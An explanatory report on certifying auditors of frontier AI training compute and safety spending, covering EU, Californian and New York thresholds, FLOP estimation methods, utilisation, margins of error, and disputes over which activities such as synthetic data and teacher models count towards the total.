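# Certifying auditors of AI training compute and safety spending

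## What would these auditors check, and who relies on the figures?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims that outsiders can rarely check about how much computation they used to train a model and how much they spend on safety. Safety spending may mean money, staff time or computing capacity that a company says it devotes to making AI less dangerous. Lawmakers already use the computation figure to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. They don't yet use the safety figure this way, though companies sometimes volunteer one. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI.

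An independent auditor would examine a developer's figure for training compute or safety spending and report whether it is right. Certification would be formal proof that the auditor knows how to do this. But an auditor can only judge a figure against a definition, and most of the difficulty arises because neither figure has a settled one.

### What a compute figure measures

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and a training run sets their values. The developer's chips take in a batch of data, calculate the model's predictions, compare them with the data, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat these steps many thousands of times. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to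 train it. Chip makers also quote figures in FLOP per second, which measure a chip's speed rather than a total amount of computation.

Developers usually have better records of GPU-hours than of operations. A GPU-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whatever it did in that hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. At half that utilisation, the same GPU-hours would produce half the FLOP, although the chips would be busy for as long and cost as much. At 50% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP,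 the figure that matters most in European law, would take about 18.5 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 of these chips running for eleven weeks.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons to regulate AI by training compute. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts and knows it before release. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, could potentially confirm it without seeing anything proprietary. And training with more compute costs more, so rules based on compute fall on companies with the money to comply. They concede that the first reason has weakened, because newer systems gain ability from computation during use and from data generated by other models. They still rate training compute the best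 proxy available before a model's release.

### Who asks for the compute figure

The European Union's AI Act attaches the most consequences to the training compute figure. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Article 52* also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will be met, and to include the information needed to show this.

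The European Commission wants developers to report their training compute to it in FLOP, rounded to two significant figures, with a description of how they calculated it. Because developers book their chips well ahead, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, since later training can push it over. The guidelines that set out these expectations are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

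Providers also have to keep documentation. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way to show compliance, includes a *Model Documentation Form*. On it, providers record training compute to two significant figures, training time in calendar days and in hardware-days on each type of chip, and the method of measurement. They hand these over only when the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, requests them. National authorities get the compute to the nearest power of ten. Companies that build products on the model get no compute figure from the form. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require the list to include their compute totals.

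None of this obliges anybody to check the figure, though the Commission has the power to. It can request information from a provider, and *Article 92* allows it to evaluate models and appoint independent experts to do so, on terms detailed in a 2026 Commission implementing regulation. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has also been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers allow investigations but do not set up routine audits. In November 2026 a group of civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify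 such claims, and gave compute use as an example.

California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications along with the original run. What such totals should include is disputed. A company that passes the threshold, or sets out to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to publish the compute total, though. The transparency report for a new model covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. In practice a developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the statute assigns no outside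 party to confirm this.

California's legislators saw the problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. One factor the department must consider is whether parties other than the developer can verify who the definitions cover.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold. Its duties closely follow California's and do not appear to include publishing a compute total or having an outsider check it. The threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers above 10^26 to report their training activities, security measures and safety-test results to the US Department of Commerce. It also required owners of very large computing clusters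 to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The cluster reports would have helped check the developers' reports, since a cluster's computing power limits how much computation it can do in a month, but the order did not provide for independent auditors to compare the two.

### Who would use a safety-spending figure

No law in the EU, California or New York appears to require a developer to state what it spends on safety. California's list of required disclosures doesn't include it, and the EU's documentation form has a field for the megawatt-hours used in training but none for safety spending. Accounting standards require companies to disclose their total research and development spending, but don't require a separate line for AI safety.

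Legislators would still need the safety spending figure if they ever set a minimum share of spending for safety, as some proposals would have them do. Investors, customers, prospective employees and the public might also want to know whether a company that markets itself as careful spends accordingly. A developer that publishes such a figure also takes on some legal risk. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An invented safety budget might fall under that ban, though this reading is untested.

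### What an auditor's conclusion is made of

Accountants have a standard process for examining somebody else's claim, called an assurance engagement. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that a training run used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer is the responsible party, which answers for the figure, and its declaration is the statement under examination. The criteria are the definitions and measurement rules that the figure should follow, which here would be the Commission's guidance on which computation to include and its allowance for an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. The evidence might consist of job records, chip specifications, cloud provider invoices and measurements of utilisation. An independent practitioner gathers that evidence, compares the statement with the criteria and writes a conclusion for the people who will use the figure. The engagement depends on the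 criteria, because without them two honest practitioners could count different things and neither would be wrong.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the type of engagement. For reasonable assurance, the level used in an annual audit of a company's accounts, the practitioner tests extensively and gives a positive opinion that the figure is correct in all important respects. This provides high confidence but not a guarantee. Limited assurance involves less testing, much of it asking staff questions and checking whether the numbers are consistent, and the practitioner concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Agreed-upon procedures produce no opinion. The practitioner carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the findings, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. A finding might be that the GPU-hours logged in March differ from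 the cloud invoice by 0.4%.

An error is material if it would change what a user of the figure decides. When that decision depends on a legal threshold, materiality depends on how close the figure is to the threshold. With the Commission's 30% margin of error, a declared 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a true value of about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 throughout. A declared 9 × 10^24 could mean anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so an error within the margin could change whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. The same is true of declared figures from roughly 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. A developer far above that range could be wrong by a factor of two and owe the same duties, unless it contests its classification, in which case the Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold. Nobody can make this calculation for safety spending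 yet, because no legal decision depends on a particular amount.

Even a perfect audit of one declared run would not show whether the developer had other runs that it never declared. Erben and colleagues treat checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones as separate problems. The methods they discuss include checking whether two ways of measuring the same run agree, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

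### What "certified" would and would not mean

The differences between certification, accreditation, registration and licensing matter here, though people use the terms almost interchangeably. Certification shows that a person is competent, usually through an examination and some required experience. Accreditation shows that a body is fit to certify people or verify figures. Registration means being on an official list, which may involve little scrutiny. Licensing is legal permission to practise.

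Established fields combine them. In the United States, a state board licenses certified public accountants, and an accountant's firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a federal overseer, before it can audit a listed company. In the EU's carbon market, national bodies accredit the firms that verify companies' emissions reports. An examination in compute auditing would, on its own, only certify people. It would not oblige a developer to open its records to them or a regulator to accept their signature. Those obligations depend on the laws about who may audit.

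### Auditing a total and testing a model

Most people now called AI auditors do a different job. They test models for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators give it questions and tasks, try to get round its refusals, and judge its answers, often with help from specialists. The results depend a good deal on the evaluators' effort and skill, and a model may have a capability that they fail to find. The European Commission expects that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, and plans to take this into account in its enforcement.

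Someone auditing a compute total might never need to run the model. They would examine records of what the chips did, which takes the skills of a data-centre engineer and an accountant more than those of a biologist or a hacker. An evaluator cannot determine the total by talking to the finished model, because its answers do not reveal how many operations were used to train it. The model's ability is also an unreliable guide, since better training methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level.

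In theory, the compute auditor has the easier task. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them. But it lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The methods it lists include audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms built into the hardware and protection for whistleblowers. The Board also holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Its view that outsiders could verify compute assumes that the auditor gets access to the developer and that everyone agrees on what to count.

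Under the EU's procedure, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission expects it to support that argument with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A compute auditor could confirm the FLOP figure that created the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission would need a model evaluator's evidence to judge whether to lift it.

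## How is training compute calculated, and how far can two careful estimates differ?

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in two ways. It can work out how much arithmetic the training needs from the model's design and the amount of training data, or it can multiply the time the chips ran by the rate at which they did arithmetic. Both calculations are simple, and a developer with good records should get similar answers from them. Erben and colleagues point out that details such as chip drivers and how software is compiled affect how many operations actually run, so any declared total is an approximation.

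### Calculating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, each token goes through a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the chip performs for one parameter when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. The backward pass takes about four. Two calculate how the error depends on the incoming number, so that the chip can send the correction back to earlier layers. The other two calculate how the error depends on the parameter itself and add the result to a total for the whole batch of data.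 If the developer freezes part of a model so that its parameters don't change, the chip skips these last two operations, and the count for the frozen parameters falls from six to four.

A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and is trained on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws.

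Two counting conventions affect the total. First, a token counts every time the model trains on it. In one worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, a language model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula uses the product, about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the total 164 times too low. Second, some chips do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and some papers report the number of steps. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, counts each of these steps as two FLOP, which matches how manufacturers state chip speeds. A developer that counted each step as one would halve its total.

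### When six is the wrong number

The formula applies to dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and pass each token through only a few of them. For these models, the calculation should count only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters. If the invented model had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion of them per token, its training would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. An auditor who overlooked that restriction would overstate this model's compute tenfold.

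The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other. A language model's attention mechanism compares each token with the ones before it, so the work per token grows with the context, the length of text that the model processes at once. For a standard design, the extra work as a fraction of the formula's result is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. If the invented model has a width of 16,384, contexts of 8,192 tokens add about 4% and contexts of 131,072 tokens add about 67%. The 4% alone would raise its total from 9.6 × 10^25 to almost exactly 10^26.

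Real runs mix short and long contexts. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model mostly on examples of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate this model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation. They consider the gap small and recommend the short formula for most purposes. They would use the detailed version if most training used very long texts, or if the chip-based estimate came out very different. The short formula seems reasonable for a model at four times the EU threshold, but a 7% gap would determine whether the invented model exceeds it.

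The Commission's guidelines restrict the short formula to models that are large relative to their context, but they appear to state the test wrongly. A footnote compares the number of parameters with one twelfth of the context length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of a hundred million tokens. The test makes sense if it uses the model's width, which is typically in the thousands, instead of the number of parameters.

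Recomputation can make a bigger difference than context. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again later. A run that repeats its whole forward pass this way performs eight operations per parameter per token, which raises the invented model's total to 1.28 × 10^26. The repeated work adds nothing to the model's abilities, and the Commission lets providers leave it out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything the developer expends. They expect developers to exploit exclusions, so they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidance that leaves out recomputation. California's SB 53 does not address recomputation, so the invented developer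 could defend a figure on either side of 10^26.

The choice between counting useful operations and counting executed ones also arises with some training methods that involve many multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues would count these operations because the hardware carries them out. When half of a model's parameters are set to zero in a regular pattern, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations that involve non-zero parameters. These positions conflict only if the chip multiplies by the zeros instead of skipping them. Repeated work after a chip failure probably matters less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered its utilisation by only about 1%.

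### Calculating from the chips

The chip-based calculation multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Suppose the invented developer used 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. That is 72 million GPU-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The Commission's guidelines put the H100's peak rate at 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) operations a second. At that rate, the chips would have performed 2.56 × 10^26 operations over the 60 days. No training run comes close to sustaining the peak rate, so the actual total depends on what share of it the run achieved.

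| Utilisation | Total for 72 million H100-hours | Against the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | below |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP | below |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP | below |
| 39% | 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP | at the line |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP | above |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP | above |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP | above |

With the same chips, dates and cloud invoice, a model could be above or below the threshold, depending on utilisation. The cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and Nvidia publishes their peak rate, but normally only the developer can measure utilisation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check what the developer reports.

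Chips run below their peak speed mostly because they wait for data from memory or other chips, or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% of peak for training language models. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. Even with the narrower range, estimates for the invented run go from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26 operations.

Utilisation also has more than one meaning. Engineers usually report model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token needs in theory and divided by the chips' peak rate. A developer that puts this percentage into the chip-based formula gets the model-based estimate back, because it used the parameter and token counts to calculate the percentage. The two totals will agree perfectly, but neither can be used to check the other. An independent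 check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' own counters. These also count recomputed work, so the result should be somewhat higher than the total of useful operations.

Nvidia's standard monitoring software displays another figure, called "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time the chip was running anything. It can be 100% even when the chip is doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" in its guidelines without defining it, but its formula only works if this means the chip's actual rate of arithmetic as a share of its peak rate.

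An auditor can sometimes show that a run stayed below a legal compute threshold without measuring utilisation. No chip exceeds its peak speed, so assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit on a run's compute. On H100s with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million GPU-hours, and 10^26 takes at least 28 million. If the auditor can confirm that the whole run used fewer GPU-hours than the minimum for a threshold, the run did not reach it.

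*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, uses the Commission's chip-based method to estimate that the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on about 88,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. At full peak, those hours would give 7.1 × 10^23, still far below 10^25, so the choice of utilisation rate didn't affect the model's legal status. The developer used a separate rate for each stage of training, measured on the smaller model, and got 2.2 times the total that a flat 30% would have given. The implied average is about 65%, above the ranges that Erben and colleagues and Epoch give. The report describes the flat 30% as conservative, but it would have more than halved the total, and the cautious assumption for a developer that wants to be sure it hasn't crossed a threshold is a high utilisation rate.

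### Number formats and chip types

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, and halving the number of bits per number typically doubles it. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the peak is about twice as high, and a run at 40% of that peak would perform 2.05 × 10^26 operations in the invented developer's 72 million GPU-hours.

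The Commission and Epoch both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule, arguing that for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches to a less precise format gets more FLOP out of the same chips, so under this rule it has to declare more.

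The peak rate and the utilisation must refer to the same number format. If a developer measured 40% utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then multiplied by the 16-bit peak, it would report half the true figure. It is also easy to overstate compute, because Nvidia's headline rates for the H100 assume that the chip can skip half of the parameters because they are zero, and these rates are twice what ordinary training can reach. Outsiders have a similar problem when the format isn't reported. Epoch's example is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single V100 chip. The MedBERT paper reports neither the precision nor whether training used the chip's fast units for matrix arithmetic, and the answer could change the total by a factor of four.

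Most training runs use a mixture of number formats. Erben and colleagues think this matters little because nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the 32-bit operations around it are too few to affect the total much. They suggest using the peak rate of the smallest format when programs with different formats share a chip, although this may overstate the total.

They are less convincing on BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters that replaces most multiplication with addition. They suggest that the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, dividing six by the saving in energy per operation, about 38-fold. But using less energy per operation doesn't lower the total under a rule that counts all operations equally.

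Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, usually by comparing peak rates. An H100 is worth 3.3 of the older A100 chips at the peak rate the Commission assumes for the A100. The invented run's 72 million H100-hours would be about 237 million A100-hours, so a figure in GPU-hours means little without the type of chip. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in a quarter, while their combined computing power had doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

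These equivalents describe capacity, not how much arithmetic the chips did, since utilisation varies between chips and between runs. For a run on several types of chip, the Commission has providers average the peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. Suppose 10,000 H100s ran for 60 days and 10,000 A100s ran for only the first 30. Multiplying the average rate by the chip-days used would give a total 15% too low. Under the guidelines, providers avoid this error by calculating separately for each period in which the number of chips is constant, then adding the results. Calculating separately for each type of chip would be simpler, and would allow each type its own utilisation.

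### Reinforcement learning

The model-based formula works best for pre-training, in which the model learns from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains once on every generated token, the total is eight operations per active parameter for each token. If it trains on only one token in five, the total for each token it trains on is sixteen, ten for generation and six for training, and the model-based formula includes only the six.

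Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Anyone who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Some later stages of training, however, use too little compute to matter. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues estimate that learning from pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The first figure does not include the compute used to generate the answers.

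Models that reason at length before answering probably lie somewhere in between, but most developers don't disclose enough to tell where. Erben and colleagues name the Chinese company DeepSeek as the exception and say that reinforcement learning took a significant share of its compute.

The chip-based method automatically includes generation, as long as it ran on the developer's own chips. But generation needs its own utilisation figure, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chips often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to a long reinforcement learning stage could overstate the total considerably.

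If the developer bought the outputs from another company, it has no chip records for them. Casper and colleagues would then accept a reasonable estimate, based for example on the market price of compute, if the developer documents its method. The counting rule determines whether such outputs belong in the total.

### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues report a comparison, based on Epoch's data, of 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate compute both ways. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4, with a stated uncertainty of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods stayed within a factor of two of each other even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Differences of this size matter little when charting the growth of training compute, which spans many powers of ten, but they are large when deciding whether a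 model crosses a legal threshold. A developer with complete records should be able to estimate compute more accurately than researchers working from published papers.

Epoch prefers the model-based method when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require it to assume a utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or dataset size. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a regulator can demand the measured utilisation, which outside researchers usually can't do.

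In an annex, Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. For the invented model, with 9.6 × 10^25 from the design and 1.03 × 10^26 from the chips, this gives 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. An auditor would learn more from both figures and an explanation of why they differ than from the average.

### The Commission's margin of error

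The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as the total is, in their "best judgement", within the 30% margin. Providers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines justify the margin partly on the grounds that compute is hard to estimate before training ends. But the same margin applies after training, when the developer knows how many tokens it used and could have measured the utilisation.

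The 30% margin allows two compliant estimates of the same run to differ by a factor of up to 1.86. If the true total is 10^26 FLOP, a provider could report anything from 7.7 × 10^25, which reaches the true total when increased by 30%, to 1.43 × 10^26, which reaches it when reduced by 30%. A typical disagreement between the two methods would fit within this range, as would the difference between 35% and 40% utilisation.

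The margin applies only to reports under the EU's rules. California's SB 53 prescribes neither a method nor a margin, even though the invented example falls right at its threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish guidance on methods and tolerable error, which would help here.

The European Commission says it will review its guidelines when experience or technology requires, and it is unclear whether it has already done so. Its web page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and showed no revision in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two other dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The second may be the original date with the wrong year, and the update doesn't mention any change to the calculation method or the 30% margin. An auditor would still have to confirm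 which version applied when the developer made its declaration.

### Estimates from outside

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, the usual source is Epoch's database. Some of its estimates rest on a single disclosed fact. OpenAI said it trained a version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch assumes 16-bit numbers, a peak rate of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the same disclosure would give 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

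When even less is known about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. It tests the fit by leaving out some of the benchmark results. The method assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the others did, so Epoch has sometimes limited the comparison to models of similar efficiency. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume that relationship.

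Epoch labels its entries by confidence, and each label stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute estimate may be more precise than its label implies. GPT-4 is labelled "speculative" because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP would range from about 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, to about 3 × 10^27, thirty times the Californian one. Even a confident estimate of 10^26 would range from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. A regulator can use estimates this uncertain to help decide which developers to question, but not to show that a declared figure near a threshold is wrong.

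The most direct test of these intervals would be to check how often developers' later disclosures have fallen inside them, but Epoch's methods page doesn't report this. The Commission could provide data for the test by publishing the compute figures that developers now have to send it.

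## Which activities count towards the total?

Someone has to decide which computation counts towards the total before anyone multiplies chips by hours or parameters by tokens. That decision can change the total more than any uncertainty about utilisation.

Suppose a second hypothetical developer keeps perfect records. It used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a new model and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It had already used 5 × 10^25 to train an earlier model, the teacher, which wrote text for the new model to learn from. Writing this text took another 1 × 10^25. Developers call this technique distillation, and they call text that a model writes for training synthetic data. The developer also used 1 × 10^25 on training runs that it abandoned.

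| What goes into the total | Running total (10^25 FLOP) | Against the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | below |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.5 | below |
| Synthetic data | 10.5 | above |
| Abandoned runs | 11.5 | above |
| Training the teacher model | 16.5 | above |

When items are added in this order, the model crosses California's threshold only once the total includes synthetic data. After reinforcement learning is counted, adding any one of the other three items instead would also take the total over the threshold. The highest total is just over twice the lowest, a larger difference than the factor of 1.4 that typically separates the two methods of calculation.

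Two competent auditors could examine these records, find no errors and certify different figures. One might read California's law as covering only the training of the model itself, and certify 9.5 × 10^25. The other might follow the European Commission's rule, which includes most synthetic data, and certify 10.5 × 10^25. Only the second figure would make the model a frontier model in California. The developer's European duties would be the same either way, because all five totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the same disagreement would determine whether it crossed the EU's threshold.

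The choice of which activities to count used to matter less. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Counting everything else would then have added at most about 11% to a pre-training figure, compared with 106% in the invented example. Epoch AI argues that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training in reasoning, and that current rules often leave out the compute these use.

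### What each rule includes

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, explicitly including reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the law, *California's SB 53*, describes this as a cumulative total. The statute lists no exclusions and doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular anything that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The guidelines also list computation that providers may leave out. The Commission concedes that the methods are too varied, and change too fast, for a complete list. This cumulative total applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model belongs in that class. For other general-purpose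 models, "training compute" means only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, so an auditor in Europe has to know which of the two totals the developer has declared.

The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, is narrower in places because it focuses on what ends up in the finished model. For example, it leaves out discarded versions on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It has no rule for synthetic data or teacher models.

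Casper, Bailey and Schreier knew of no other public guidelines when they wrote their seven principles. The principles aim to leave developers fewer ways to game the figure, to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and to let companies and governments apply the rules consistently. They prefer to count whatever the developer expends because of the first aim, and they call for official guidance because of the third. The second aim is in tension with the first, because exempting safety work creates an exclusion that developers could use to game the figure.

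| Activity | SB 53 | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | in | in | in |
| Fine-tuning | in | in | in, by implication |
| Reinforcement learning | in | in, except training the reward model | in, by implication |
| Synthetic data | no rule | in, unless the data are public | no rule |
| Training a teacher model | no rule | out | no rule |
| Abandoned runs | no rule | out, unless the final model reuses their parameters | out |
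| Safety work | no exemption | testing out, safety training in | no general rule |
| Someone else's open-weight model | in, on the likeliest reading | in, though small modifications bring no duties | no rule for a single base model |

The three documents agree about training the model itself and disagree mostly about computation done elsewhere that influenced it. The reward model in the third row is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission lets providers leave out the computation used to train it. The guidelines don't mention the computation used to score the answers, although the general principle suggests that it belongs in the total.

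Erben and colleagues had recommended a rule much like the Commission's, under which computation counts unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They also warned that the Act's term "cumulative" needed further clarification. The Commission's list of exclusions partly clarifies the term, but several exclusions are hard to apply.

### Synthetic data

The Commission's rule for synthetic data covers the forward passes that generate it, including those for data the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer should count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If the invented developer's teacher model generated ten texts of equal length for every one the developer kept, counting only the kept texts would cut the compute for synthetic data from 1 × 10^25 to 0.1 × 10^25. That would bring the total with reinforcement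 learning to 9.6 × 10^25, back below California's threshold.

The guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results. Suppose a developer produces ten batches of text and keeps one. The other nine count towards the total if they are discarded data, but not if they are failed experiments. An auditor would need to know why the developer generated each batch, which a record of chip use alone wouldn't show.

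The exemption for public data is also odd. The Commission exempts it because publicly accessible synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, which makes sense when a developer collects web pages and can't tell which ones a chatbot wrote. But the wording also seems to cover data that the developer generated itself and then published. The developer could know exactly how much computation that data took and still leave it out of the total. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become public, so a developer just over the threshold might get under it by releasing a synthetic dataset.

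Companies that sell synthetic data to developers may not disclose how much they generated or rejected. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, would have let developers use reasonable estimates if they documented their method. The final text doesn't include this allowance for purchased data, but it says providers should explain how they approximated anything they couldn't measure.

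### Teacher models

The teacher model is the largest disputed item in the invented example. The Commission counts the computation the teacher used to write the text, if the text isn't public, but not the computation used to train the teacher. It gives no reason for this. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with its principle of counting everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, because the teacher's training gave it the skills that the student model learns.

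Curl (2025) discusses the same question under California's SB 53 in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. A distilled model can rival its teacher, the larger model it learns from, while using far less compute in its own training. Curl suggests California may need to count the teacher's compute too, since a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and distil it into a smaller model that falls outside the law.

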